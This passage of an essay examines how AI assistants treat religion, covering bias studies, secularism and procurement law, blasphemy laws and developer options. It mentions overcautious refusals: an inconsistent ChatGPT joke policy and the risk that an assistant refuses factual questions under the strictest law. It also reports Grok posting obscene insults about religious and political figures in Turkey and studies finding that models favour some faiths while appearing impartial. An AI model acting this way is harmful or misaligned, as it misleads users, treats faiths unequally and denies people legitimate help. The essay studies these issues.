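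Israelsen and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows what ideal behaviour would look like but that current behaviour is clearly unsatisfactory. It is hard to establish that current behaviour is unsatisfactory without knowing what would be ideal. Their complaint about inconsistency is better supported. Assistants differ in whether they present Buddhism as a promising path or a romantic mistake, and few users would guess that their choice of assistant affects this.

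### When the model knows the user's religion

Models that don't mention religion by default can readily bring it up when given a cue. For *When Personalization Becomes Bias*, Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write financial advice for 432 simulated meetings about buying shares, a house or life insurance. The prompts gave the religion of both adviser and client, each of whom was Christian, Muslim, Hindu or not religious.

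Only 12–18% of the answers were free of what the researchers counted as religious bias. When adviser and client shared a faith, the advice almost always referred to it, and advice to clients with no religion often appealed to the adviser's faith. Advice on life insurance used stronger religious language than advice on shares. The researchers studied the framing of the advice but not whether its financial substance changed.

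The result partly reflects the set-up, because telling a model that the adviser is Hindu and the client Muslim suggests that these facts matter. Some religious content would also be useful, since many Muslims avoid interest and would want to know whether a mortgage charges it. Appealing to the adviser's faith when the client has none is harder to defend. It resembles the promotion of belief by stealth, which Ofcom forbids in religious programmes.

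The AllFaith researchers are concerned with help that users don't get, while Khan and colleagues, in their financial study, are concerned with identities that users didn't choose to bring into the conversation. Both concerns are reasonable, but they can conflict. Suggesting that a client pray before a big decision would earn full marks on AllFaith and could count as bias in the financial study. Together, the studies suggest that models are not averse to religion and mostly respond to cues in the prompt. As assistants remember more about their users, religious content may therefore become more common for some people without any developer deciding that it should.

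### Secular values, language and country of origin

Many researchers describe AI models as Western and secular, based largely on surveys written for people. The World Values Survey, which has interviewed people in about 100 countries since the 1980s, places societies on a scale from traditional to secular-rational, partly by asking how important God is in their lives. Tao and colleagues (2024) put ten of its questions to five OpenAI models and found that the answers most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. When asked to answer as a person from a particular country, the newer models came closer to that country's real answers in 71–81% of cases.

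However, "Western" does not always mean "secular", since Americans are more traditional on this scale than Swedes or Japanese. Some studies also find that models lean towards particular religions. Khan and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which models drew disproportionately on Judaism, Christianity and Islam in answering moral dilemmas, and work from 2025 in which they over-represented Hinduism in stories about Indian life events. A model may leave religion out of an answer about grief but default to the locally dominant religion in a story about a wedding.

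The language of a prompt changes a model's answers, though not always in the expected direction. Durmus and colleagues (2023) translated international survey questions and found that asking in a country's language did not reliably bring a model's answers closer to the views of people there. In *Having Beer after Prayer?*, Naous and colleagues (2024) found that models often preferred Western names, foods and drinks even in Arabic sentences with an Arab setting. In another experiment that Khan and colleagues describe, models wrote debates between followers of different religions, and the Christian won disproportionately often whether the prompt was in Arabic, English or Russian.

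Buyl and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to describe prominent political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations, then measured how favourable the descriptions were. The descriptions reflected systematically different values depending on which part of the world the model came from, and the same model could differ from one language to another. They concluded that maximal neutrality may be "fundamentally impossible to achieve" (quoted in Wingate and colleagues).

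Wingate and colleagues cite this study as evidence that models share a Western, secular-rationalist baseline, but it fits that claim poorly because its main result is that models diverge. Models may differ in their political judgements yet be alike in their silence about religion. Chinese and American models gave very different accounts of politically sensitive subjects, but both left religion out of everyday advice. The models in the conversion study did not divide by country of origin either, since the four that disfavoured Buddhism were two American and two Chinese models.

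There is little evidence on how AI assistants treat religion in languages other than English. AllFaith translated every question into English, and the conversion study used an English prompt and left other languages for later work. Neither study shows how an assistant answers a bereaved user who writes in Urdu, Tamil or Arabic, where ordinary condolences often mention God.

### Erasure or reticence

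Wingate and colleagues think AI assistants' silence about religion risks erasing it from the conversations that shape society. They borrow the term "symbolic annihilation" from the media scholars George Gerbner and Larry Gross, who argued in 1976 that appearing in the media signals that a group exists and matters, and that absence signals the opposite. On this view, a single answer that omits religion does little harm, but millions of answers that mention therapists and coaches without mentioning priests or imams lead users to think that serious advice leaves religion out.

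A rival interpretation is that the models are behaving as a considerate stranger would. A doctor who does not mention God to a new patient has not erased religion, and the patient can bring it up. Wingate and colleagues accept that developers may reasonably worry about seeming to proselytise. Some believers may also prefer the silence because they would rather hear about prayer from their minister than from a machine.

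Which reading is right depends partly on what the models say in place of religion. If they only gave advice about sleep, food and friends, their reticence about religion would be fairly even-handed, because such advice doesn't promote anyone's view of life. But in informal trials before the main study, Wingate and colleagues noticed that models readily offered philosophical accounts of meaning and rarely religious ones. An assistant that suggests Stoicism to a mourner but never the Psalms leaves out religious views of life while offering secular ones. The benchmark did not count secular philosophies, so it can't confirm the pattern, but the same 27 models and 150 questions would be enough to test it.

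The conversion study also complicates the idea that the models are reticent about religion. A civil servant who doesn't bring up religion would be expected to stay even-handed when a citizen does, but the models, though quiet until someone asks, often then favor one side. Grok 4.20 shows that how often a model brings up religion reveals little about which way it leans when asked. It mentioned religion more than most models in everyday advice, but it was also unusually encouraging to users who wanted to become atheists or agnostics.

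Neither side has yet asked bereaved people which kind of answer helps them. The obvious experiment is to give bereaved volunteers in several countries different versions of an answer, one without religion, one with a sentence about it and one with a question about it, and ask which helped. For now, the erasure argument depends on a survey about conversations between neighbours, and the reticence argument depends on an analogy with doctors.

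## Do state secularism rules bind privately built AI?

Constitutional rules on religion bind governments and those who act for them, and a company that offers an assistant to the public is normally neither. No secularist law required companies to build assistants that seldom mention religion. Constitutional rules can still affect a company if it helps run a public service, or if a government makes neutrality a condition of buying its product.

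### State action and speech rights in the United States

Under the American state-action doctrine, constitutional limits apply to private parties only when their conduct counts as the government's own. In the leading recent case, New York City had chosen a private non-profit, Manhattan Neighborhood Network (MNN), to run cable television channels on which any member of the public could broadcast. MNN showed a film criticising it and then suspended the film's two producers, who sued, claiming that MNN had violated their right to free speech.

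In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the US Supreme Court ruled for MNN by 5 to 4. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that a private body may count as the state when it performs a function "traditionally exclusively reserved to the State". Running elections is such a function, but hosting other people's speech is not. According to Justia's summary of the holding, a government licence, contract, monopoly or extensive regulation does not turn a company into the state. Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in dissent that the city had a duty to keep the channels open, which MNN took on when it accepted the job.

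An assistant that answers the public's questions about faith and grief clearly falls outside Kavanaugh's test, because clergy, friends and newspapers have always done so. Two older cases, both listed in Midpage's *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), show how the test works for contractors. In *West v. Atkins* (1988), a private doctor who treated prisoners under contract acted for the state, because the state owed its prisoners medical care. In *Rendell-Baker v. Kohn* (1982), a private school funded almost entirely by public money did not act for the state when it dismissed teachers. So a company can become a state actor by taking over a duty that the constitution places on government, but not merely by receiving public money.

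Companies also have free-speech rights. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that limited how social media platforms could remove or demote posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court returned both cases to the lower courts without deciding whether the laws were valid, but Goldman (2024) regards Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion as a strong endorsement of platforms' speech rights. Mondaq's *Can States Control Your Social Media Scroll* quotes her statement that a state may not interfere with private speech "to advance its own vision of ideological balance". A law that ordered assistants to mention prayer, or never to mention it, would face the same objection.

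It is unclear how far *Moody* protects an AI assistant's answers. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class* (McBrien, 2024) interprets the decision as mainly covering a platform's enforcement of its own content guidelines. In a concurrence reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog, Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that the First Amendment protects an algorithm that carries out people's editorial choices but may not protect one that just shows users whatever it predicts they will like. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

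Under Barrett's reasoning, a developer with a written policy on religion would have a stronger claim to protection than one whose assistant stopped mentioning religion by accident during training. The AllFaith researchers suspect that such an accident is what happened.

### The French contractor rule

French law extends neutrality further into the private sector. Article 1 of the *Loi du 24 août 2021* (2021) covers public contracts whose purpose is wholly or partly to carry out a public service. The contractor must treat the service's users equally and ensure respect for "the principles of laïcité and neutrality". French courts had already applied these principles to private bodies running public services. The 2021 law added a requirement to write them into contracts, with checks and penalties.

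The finance ministry's legal department explains the rule to public buyers in the Direction des Affaires juridiques' *Mise en œuvre de l’article 1er de la loi n° 2021-1109* (2022). It sets three conditions, all of which must hold:

- The agreement is a public contract.
- Its purpose is to carry out all or part of a public service.
- The contractor's employees, or others under its direction, take part in that service.

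The rule normally doesn't cover contracts for support functions, such as guarding a building or filling vending machines. But it can cover a support function that the service depends on, as hospitals depend on cleaning.

An assistant that answers claimants' questions seems closer to the hospital cleaner than to the vending machine, because for many claimants it is the service. The third condition is harder to meet. The developer's engineers may never deal with a claimant, and the assistant is not an employee, so on the department's reading a company that only licenses software might escape the duty. One answer is that the law first places a general duty on the contractor and then mentions staff as a particular case of it. A public buyer could avoid the argument by stating in the contract that the duty covers automated replies.

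The department counts it as a breach to direct religious propaganda at users or to handle a request less diligently because of the user's real or supposed beliefs. Its model clauses provide for a fixed penalty for each breach and another for each day without corrective action. A contractor that does nothing to stop such conduct commits a serious breach, which can end the contract. The model clauses also require contractors to tell users how to report a breach, which would be useful for an AI assistant because few officials will read its conversations.

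### Workplace neutrality and EU regulation

Outside public services, EU law lets companies adopt neutrality policies but does not require them to. Samira Achbita, a receptionist for the security company G4S in Belgium, lost her job in 2006 because she wanted to wear a headscarf at work. In *Achbita* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination. Such a ban could still be indirect discrimination unless the company pursued neutrality consistently and limited the ban to what was necessary, for example to staff who met customers.

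*WABE* (2021), which joined the cases of a carer at a German nursery company and a sales assistant at a chain of chemists, made the test stricter. The court held that an employer must show a genuine need for neutrality, such as parents' wishes about how carers look after their children, and not just a preference for it. It added that banning only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because the ban would affect people whose religion requires a particular head covering.

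Both rulings protect employees, so a company can make its assistant neutral without proving any need for neutrality. The reasoning about conspicuous signs still applies. A rule that bars an assistant from "organised religion" while allowing it to recommend mindfulness appears general but would affect some traditions far more than others.

The EU's AI Act regulates systems mainly by their use and imposes no general duty of religious neutrality. Its strictest ordinary duties cover high-risk uses, including deciding who is eligible for public benefits and grading pupils. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), amendments now in force postponed these duties for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An assistant that only explains how to claim a benefit would probably not be high-risk. The amendments also widen the legal basis for processing some personal data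 to detect bias, which may help developers test how their assistants treat users of different faiths.

The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026, and the additional duties begin in January 2027 (European Commission, *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*, 2026). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses to fundamental rights. Article 34 of the *Digital Services Act* (European Union, 2022) names several of these rights, including non-discrimination and freedom of expression. It does not name freedom of religion, but the list is not exhaustive (Verfassungsblog, 2022), and the article covers harm to any fundamental right.

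ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act may not cover conversations about religion. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and a user can chat without searching the web. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must also assess. If so, the assessment could plausibly cover a tendency to encourage some religious conversions more than others, and approved outside researchers could ask for data to study it.

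### When a benefits office's assistant recommends prayer

Suppose a woman tells a benefits office's AI assistant that her payment is late, she owes rent and she cannot sleep. The assistant explains how to follow up on the claim and then advises her to pray. The office bought the assistant from a commercial developer, and neither the office nor the developer gave it instructions about religion.

India and the United Kingdom each have their own test for whether such rules bind a private body. Article 12 of India's constitution defines "the State" to include government and "other authorities", and courts ask whether the government dominates a body financially, functionally and administratively. Britain's Human Rights Act 1998 covers anyone with "functions of a public nature", so it can apply to a contractor. In 2007 the House of Lords held by 3 to 2 that a private care home was not performing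 such a function when it housed council-funded residents. Parliament reversed the result for care homes but did not change the general test.

| Law | The office | The developer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | May have breached the Establishment Clause, depending on which test a court applies | No constitutional breach, since a contract does not make it a state actor |
| France | Has breached its duty of neutrality | Has breached its duty if the contract makes it part of the public service |
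| AI Act and Digital Services Act | Probably no breach | Probably no breach from one reply |
| India | Bound as part of the State, but one general suggestion to pray is a weak case | Not bound unless the government dominates it |
| England | Bound by human-rights and equality law, but no rule bars a public body from mentioning prayer | Bound only if answering claimants is a public function |

France is the only country in the table where the advice is plainly unlawful. The office cannot blame the developer, because it chose to let the assistant speak for a public service.

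An American claimant would also struggle to get a remedy. Under *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), a city is liable for damages only if its policy or custom caused the violation. It would be hard to call one unexpected reply a policy. If the city received complaints for months and changed nothing, her case would be stronger, much as it would be under the French penalty clauses.

The result changes if the assistant recommends prayer to Christians and a budgeting course to Muslims. That is unequal treatment by a public body, which all these legal systems restrict, including those that tolerate a general suggestion to pray. Many of them also restrict unequal treatment by private businesses. Britain's Equality Act forbids service providers to discriminate by religion or belief, and French criminal law punishes refusing someone a service because of their religion. A private developer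 may therefore have to serve customers equally regardless of religion, even where it has no duty to be neutral about religion.

Using the assistant in a school instead of an office would weaken the legal position in the United States but hardly change it in England. The US Supreme Court has been most willing to find coercion in cases involving pupils. English state schools have a duty to provide worship, so it would be odd if an assistant's suggestion to pray were unlawful in itself. However, a school that used the assistant to teach prayer as a truth would have difficulty meeting the European standard of pluralism.

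### Neutrality as a condition of purchase

A government that cannot regulate what a company's AI assistant says can still refuse to buy the assistant. President Donald Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), takes this approach. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate" AI models in the private market but must not buy models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Agencies may buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles", truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.

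Under the second principle, a model must not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. The order does not mention religious neutrality. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* presents the order as itself political, since the previous administration had treated equity as a safeguard against discrimination.

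The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had to put the principles into new contracts. By 11 March 2026, they also had to update their purchasing rules and let staff report outputs that break the principles. Sellers must at least supply their usage policy, a summary of the model, user guides and a way to send feedback. An agency may also ask how the model handles matters "subject to individual interpretation" and whether the developer changed it to comply with a foreign government's rules. The answer to the second question could reveal that Chinese rules on religion had shaped a model. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the office renews it. The Department of Energy (2026) applied it to its own purchases in May.

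The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, had more difficulty putting the principles into a contract. Its March 2026 draft named DEI as an example of forbidden dogma. The June draft dropped the example but required contractors to "ensure" compliance rather than make commercial efforts towards it (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). The final version mostly abandons the term "unbiased AI principles" and asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity (Will, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, 2026). It took effect on 19 October 2026 and overrides a seller's terms of service where they conflict (Wiley, *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, 2026).

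The executive order still binds agencies, and the GSA's clause keeps the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that such content "could mean very different things to different people". For example, a separationist could count an unrequested suggestion to pray as ideological content, while a supporter of equal treatment could apply the label to an assistant that recommends therapy to every mourner and never a church.

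The order's exception for visible judgments also fits religion badly. A developer could publish instructions telling its assistant to answer as a Catholic, and the order would arguably permit the purchase because the leaning is disclosed. But an establishment of religion is unconstitutional even when it is disclosed, so the benefits office that used the assistant would still have a legal problem.

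Purchasing rules could also influence assistants outside government, because a developer may find it cheaper to train one model for all its customers. But a developer can usually give an agency's version separate instructions, and the order lets sellers comply partly by disclosing such instructions. American law also limits the government's use of funding to control a recipient's other speech. In 2013 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that required groups receiving funds to fight AIDS to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. A rule that required a company to make its public assistant neutral as a condition of a federal contract might fail for the same reason.

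### The moral argument from power

The law leaves most developers free to favour a religion or unbelief. Even so, the best reason to hold them to something like a state's standard is the power they have.

States owe their citizens neutrality partly because their influence is so wide, and some assistants now have similar reach. According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU, almost twice the population of Germany. Users also come to depend on an assistant that remembers months of their conversations, and some have to use the one their school or employer selected.

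The US Supreme Court has treated a company like a government in a case involving religion. In the 1940s a shipbuilding company owned the whole town of Chickasaw, Alabama, including its streets. The state convicted Grace Marsh, a Jehovah's Witness, of trespassing for handing out religious literature on the pavement there. In *Marsh v. Alabama* (1946), the Court overturned the conviction, reasoning that the more owners open their property to the public, the more the public's rights limit what they may do with it. The Court later refused to extend this reasoning to shopping centres, because their owners do not run a town.

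Opponents of applying these rules to private AI point out that a company does not govern its users. When a council recommends a church, a Hindu taxpayer has helped pay for the recommendation, and the council acts in her name. Neither is true when she uses a private assistant that speaks warmly of the Bahá'í Faith. Similarly, a hotel that puts a Bible in every room does not treat Hindu guests as second-class citizens, provided it gives them the same rooms and service. This objection rules out applying most of the specific rules of state secularism to private AI, but it does not remove the concern about influence, which depends on how many people an assistant reaches and not on who pays for it.

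Competition, the usual answer to that concern, is a limited one. Users can switch assistants, and religious users can choose one built for their faith, but users won't leave over a bias they don't notice, and someone who asks only one assistant about converting has nothing to compare the answer with. Competition also works poorly where the products are alike. A mourner who wanted to hear about prayer would have gained little by switching between most of the models in the AllFaith study.

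Owners can also appeal to their own consciences. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court let a family-owned chain of craft shops refuse on religious grounds to pay for certain contraceptives in its employees' health insurance. A Catholic family that builds an assistant surely may have it recommend Mass. This claim weakens as a company grows, because thousands of shareholders and staff do not share one conscience. It also supports an assistant that speaks openly from a faith more than one that steers people who think its advice is impartial.

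Enforcement is the most serious difficulty. If a legal duty of religious neutrality covered private assistants, officials would have to decide which answers were balanced, and the GSA's trouble with "ideological content" suggests they could do this badly. China shows the danger of letting officials decide which religious teaching is acceptable. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) accepts that there may be room for narrow laws to stop powerful technology companies from swaying elections, but agrees with the Court that platforms should generally have the same editorial freedom as newspapers. Religion seems a worse subject for such a law because, unlike an election, it has no fixed date or vote count, and nobody can say how many converts there should be.

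State secularism rules do not bind private developers, but developers should accept some similar norms as moral duties, even when no law requires it. These duties are stronger when an assistant has many users, when they cannot easily leave, and when it is presented as serving everyone. A general assistant can speak more freely about religion than a French official, so it may mention a mosque or a parish to a mourner. It should not promote a faith or unbelief while appearing impartial, and it should help a Sikh as well as it helps an atheist. An assistant openly presented as Catholic should be honest about what it is, but it need not make an equal case for Buddhism.

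These duties are strongest when users cannot switch to another assistant. A pupil whose school provides only one, or a prisoner limited to the one on the prison's tablet, is in much the same position as the residents of Chickasaw. The school or prison already has legal duties to the pupil or prisoner. The developer knows more about how the assistant behaves than the school or prison does, so it should at least test the assistant for religious leanings and give the buyer the results.

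## Blasphemy and religious-insult laws as limits on AI answers

AI developers have no general legal duty to be neutral about religion, but laws against insulting religion bind companies and their users as well as officials. Such laws exist in 91 countries, which together have 57% of the world's people, according to Humanists UK's *Most people worldwide live under blasphemy laws* (2025). Twelve of these countries allow the death penalty for blasphemy or leaving a religion, 60 allow prison, and 19 impose fines or other administrative penalties.

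The figure comes from Humanists International, which campaigns for repeal and counts de facto bans as well as explicit ones. Pew Research Center's *Four-in-ten countries and territories worldwide had blasphemy laws in 2019* counted 79. USCIRF (2020), an American government commission on religious freedom, counted 84 countries but found 732 cases between 2014 and 2018 in only 41 of them. Many of the laws are therefore dormant, so a developer needs to know which ones the authorities enforce.

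### What the laws punish

| Country | Offence | Maximum penalty | Must it be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Insulting Muhammad, even by indirect insinuation | Death | No |
| Indonesia | Hostility, hatred or incitement against a religion or belief | Three years, or five for spreading it, including online | Yes |
| India | Outraging a group's religious feelings with deliberate and malicious intent | Three years | Not expressly |
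| Turkey | Denigrating the religious values of part of the population, if this could disturb public peace | One year | Yes |
| Denmark | Treating a recognised religion's scripture improperly, for example by burning it | Two years | In public, or meant for wide circulation |

The blasphemy offence in Indonesia's 1965 decree carried up to five years in prison. The wording in the table comes from the country's new criminal code, in force since January 2026. Denmark repealed its old blasphemy law in 2017 and passed the law on scriptures in 2023, after a series of Quran burnings.

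The most important difference between these laws for AI is whether an insult has to be public. A joke in a private chat probably breaks neither Turkish nor Indonesian law until the user posts it. In Pakistan, a private message can be a crime. In 2017 a court there sentenced Nadeem James, a Christian, to death over a poem that a friend said he had sent on WhatsApp. The Danish law hardly affects an assistant that writes text, because it covers the physical treatment of a book rather than speech about it.

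Foreigners face these laws too. Humanists UK's *Save Anojan Sivarasa!* (2026) describes a 24-year-old Sri Lankan migrant worker, reportedly a Hindu, who has been sentenced to death in Saudi Arabia for a Facebook comment.

### Grok in Turkey

xAI's assistant Grok posts public replies on the social network X when users tag it. In July 2025, after an update that reportedly relaxed its safety filters, it responded to Turkish users with obscenities about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk and the Prophet Muhammad, according to Bianet, a Turkish news site. A pro-government channel also reported insults to Erdoğan's late mother.

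After a court in Ankara ordered a block on 9 July 2025, Bianet reported a nationwide ban on Grok, but Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) reported that the block covered only some content. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) cites Yaman Akdeniz, a Turkish expert on internet law, who said about 50 posts were blocked. The block was probably partial, since people in Turkey could still use Grok afterwards.

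Prosecutors also opened a criminal investigation into offences that carry up to four years in prison, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom, a group of exiled Turkish journalists. The four-year maximum is for insulting the president, while the maximum for the religious offence is one year. The court might well have blocked Grok's posts even if none had mentioned Muhammad.

The company said little about Turkey. Mediaite's *Turkey Bans Elon Musk’s Grok AI Chatbot for ‘Insulting’ President Erdoğan* noted that neither Musk nor X had commented, and one of X's lawyers in Turkey confirmed the investigation to reporters (Al-Monitor (2025)). xAI did say it was removing "inappropriate posts", but in response to an outcry over antisemitic posts Grok had made in the same days. A few days later it apologised for those posts and blamed a code change that had made Grok copy the tone of users' posts.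 None of these statements challenged or accepted the Turkish law.

Turkish authorities also enforce the law against people. That summer, police arrested staff of a satirical magazine over a cartoon with a character called Muhammad. According to FIRE, an American free-speech group, the magazine said the character was an ordinary Muslim killed in an Israeli bombardment and that it had chosen the name because it is common. An AI model that writes stories with Turkish or Arab characters will often use the same name.

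### Who is responsible for generated text

Most religious-insult laws predate generative AI, and courts have yet to work out how they apply to it. The user who asked for the text, the business that deployed the assistant, and the developer could each be responsible.

The user is the easiest to prosecute, because they have a motive and usually publish the material. In July 2026 police in the Indian state of Odisha arrested a 19-year-old over AI-generated and altered images that mocked the state's chief minister (IANS's *Odisha* (2026)). In September police in Haryana arrested two people who had allegedly used a chatbot to make a violent image of a police officer (NDTV's *Haryana Police Arrest 2 For Creating Violent AI Image Of Cop* (2026)). In both cases the police pursued the people who had allegedly made and shared the images, not the companies whose tools they used. Neither case concerned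 religion, but police would probably handle a religious-insult case the same way.

A business faces more legal risk if its assistant posts replies publicly, since the business is then the publisher. Immunity laws for online platforms may not help it, because they protect companies that host other people's words.

Developers usually lack the intent that criminal laws such as India's require, so governments are more likely to block their products than to prosecute them. Developers can still lose in civil courts. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an injunction against xAI over a false statement that Grok had posted about a campaign group, and treated the statement as the company's own. In 2024 an Indian minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, accused Google's chatbot Gemini, rather than the user who had questioned it, of breaking several Indian laws. Gemini had reported that some experts call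 Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist (Nover, in *A warning from India*).

Governments have so far blocked AI products mainly for reasons other than blasphemy or religious insult. Indonesia and Malaysia suspended Grok for some weeks in January 2026 because users were making sexual images of real people with it.

AI also makes it easier to frame somebody. In July 2026, Turkish police detained Fatma Soydaş, a social media personality, for insulting religion over images that her lawyers say were altered with AI (Bianet's *Social media personality Fatma Soydaş detained for insulting religion over ‘AI-altered’ images* (2026)). Within days, a court jailed her over "obscene" content, which she says is AI-generated. Whatever the truth in her case, a fabricated insult could get someone killed in Pakistan, where mobs have murdered people because of an accusation. An assistant should refuse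 everywhere to write blasphemous messages in the name of a real private person. One can support this rule without approving of blasphemy laws.

### The human-rights dispute

In *E.S. v. Austria* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction of a woman who was fined €480 for suggesting, at seminars on Islam, that Muhammad was a paedophile. The court gave Austria wide discretion because national authorities were better placed to judge what might disturb religious peace, according to the American Society of International Law. It also found that her remarks were a generalisation without a factual basis, not an objective contribution to a debate about child marriage, according to a summary by the EU's fundamental-rights agency.

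The ruling allows such convictions but does not require them. In 2022 the same court ruled against Poland for fining a pop singer for saying that the people who wrote the Bible were drunk and smoking herbs.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, stated in 2011 that bans on disrespect for a religion violate the treaty unless they cover only advocacy of hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. The *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which experts drew up for the UN human rights office (OHCHR), recommends that states repeal blasphemy laws. It adds that freedom of religion does not include a right to have a religion that is free from criticism or ridicule.

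The Rabat Plan also proposes six questions for deciding when incitement is serious enough to be a crime:

- What was the social and political context?
- What standing did the speaker have with the audience?
- Did the speaker intend to incite hatred? Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
- How provocative and direct was the content?
- How far did it spread?
- How likely was it to cause actual harm?

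A joke about Krishna that one user reads in private would fail on intent, spread and likelihood of harm, so punishing it would be unlawful by this standard. A set of posts urging a town to drive out its Ahmadi families could meet all six conditions once the user published them. The test therefore gives developers a reason to refuse some requests in every country, based on the danger to people rather than the insult to a faith.

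In October 2026 the Swiss government, the UN human rights office and the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 published the Glion Recommendations, which apply the Rabat Plan to social media and AI. Humanists International (2026) welcomed the recommendations' call to repeal blasphemy laws. During the drafting, it had pointed out that online accusations can cross borders.

Defenders of religious-insult laws point first to the harm that insults do to believers. After a Danish newspaper published cartoons of Muhammad in 2005, the anthropologist Saba Mahmood argued that many Muslims model their lives on him and feel bound to him as if to a close relative, so an insult to him wounds them personally in a way that disagreement with a doctrine does not. Others defend the laws as a way to prevent communal violence. This argument has some force in countries where a rumour of desecration has started riots.

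Cox (2020), in *Justifying Blasphemy Laws*, argues that the Covenant can permit blasphemy laws because it lets states limit expression to protect public morals, and reverence for the sacred may be part of a society's morals. He considers some blasphemy laws far too harsh but thinks a proportionate one is possible. He warns that by excluding every such law, the Committee risks imposing "an exclusively secularist worldview" on a treaty that claims to be universal.

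Cox has a fair point about the treaty's text, which does not mention blasphemy. But the Committee had already said in 1993 that limits based on morals must not rest on a single tradition, and Pakistan's law on insulting Muhammad plainly does. A law that protected every faith and unbelief equally might meet that standard. The practical objection is stronger. The Rabat Plan reports numerous examples of authorities using such laws against religious minorities, dissenters and atheists, even when the wording was neutral. Mahmood herself doubted that courts could repair the injury, because judges tend to share the majority's sensibilities.

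The argument from injury is more persuasive as advice to an AI developer than as a defence of criminal law, because nobody is imprisoned when a company decides that its assistant will not mock what people hold sacred.

### Four ways to respond to these laws

A developer whose assistant could break a religious-insult law has four main options. The table shows how each would apply to a user in Lahore and a user in London who both ask for a joke about Muhammad.

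| Option | Lahore | London | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everywhere | No joke | No joke | The strictest law governs everyone |
| Comply by location | No joke | Joke | The developer helps to enforce the law |
| Withdraw from the country | No assistant | Joke | People in Lahore lose all the other help too |
| Resist | Joke | Joke | Users face prosecution, and the government may block the service |

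An AI assistant that applied Pakistan's blasphemy law everywhere might refuse factual questions as well as jokes. The law covers indirect insinuation, so a cautious assistant might decline to explain why an Austrian court convicted E.S., since it would have to repeat what she said.

Platforms that resist demands to remove blasphemous material sometimes succeed. Pakistan blocked Wikipedia in February 2023 because it had not removed material that regulators considered blasphemous, but the prime minister had the block lifted within days. An encyclopedia's readers take little risk, however. An AI assistant's users take more, because they ask for the text and then have it on their phones.

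Large platforms usually compromise by hiding content only in the countries whose laws forbid it. Pakistan blocked YouTube in 2012 over a film that insulted Muhammad and restored it in 2016, after Google launched a local version on which the authorities could ask it to restrict videos. Platforms estimate a user's country from the internet address, and sometimes also from the phone number, billing address or app store. This method suits posts like Grok's, because a court can list the ones to hide. Answers in a private chat can't be listed before they are written, so the developer has to instruct the model to avoid certain content for users in that country, or run a filter over its answers.

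Location-based controls leak in several ways:

- A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user in Lahore appear to be in London.
- An app may send all its requests to the developer from a server in Ireland, so the developer does not learn where the user is.
- People who run an open-weight model themselves face no check on location.
- A user in London can forward a joke to a cousin in Lahore, who then has it on their phone.

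The controls can also restrict the wrong people. If a developer inferred users' location from their language, an Urdu speaker in Bradford would get answers restricted to comply with Pakistani law. The Oversight Board found that American models applied some countries' political restrictions to users elsewhere, which suggests that this could happen even without a deliberate rule.

Following local law in each country can also make a developer an enforcer of that law. The Pakistani law against Ahmadis calling themselves Muslims also forbids them to call their places of worship mosques. An assistant that followed it would refuse to help an Ahmadi family write a wedding invitation in the family's own words. A developer can avoid this by asking whether a restriction protects the user. The assistant could protect the family by warning them that the wording could lead to prosecution. Refusing without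 explanation would protect only the company, and reporting the family would be worse.

### The joke request

In January 2023 Indian users noticed that ChatGPT would write a joke about Krishna but not about Jesus or Muhammad. A scholar of religion tried it for Religion Dispatches, an American magazine, and got the same result. According to Swarajya, a conservative Indian magazine, ChatGPT explained its refusals by saying that jokes about religious figures might offend some people. If that was the rule, it should have covered Krishna too, and the users were right to complain. Swarajya attributed the difference to training in a "Eurocentric and Abrahamic cultural setting". It could also have come from human raters who recognised a joke about Jesus as sensitive but not one about Krishna.

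A developer could defend some difference in how an AI handles jokes about religious figures. Hindus tell affectionate stories about the young Krishna stealing butter, while many Muslims object to any joke about Muhammad. But the developer would have to state this reasoning openly and apply it to every figure, including Guru Nanak, since many Sikhs feel about him much as Muslims do about Muhammad.

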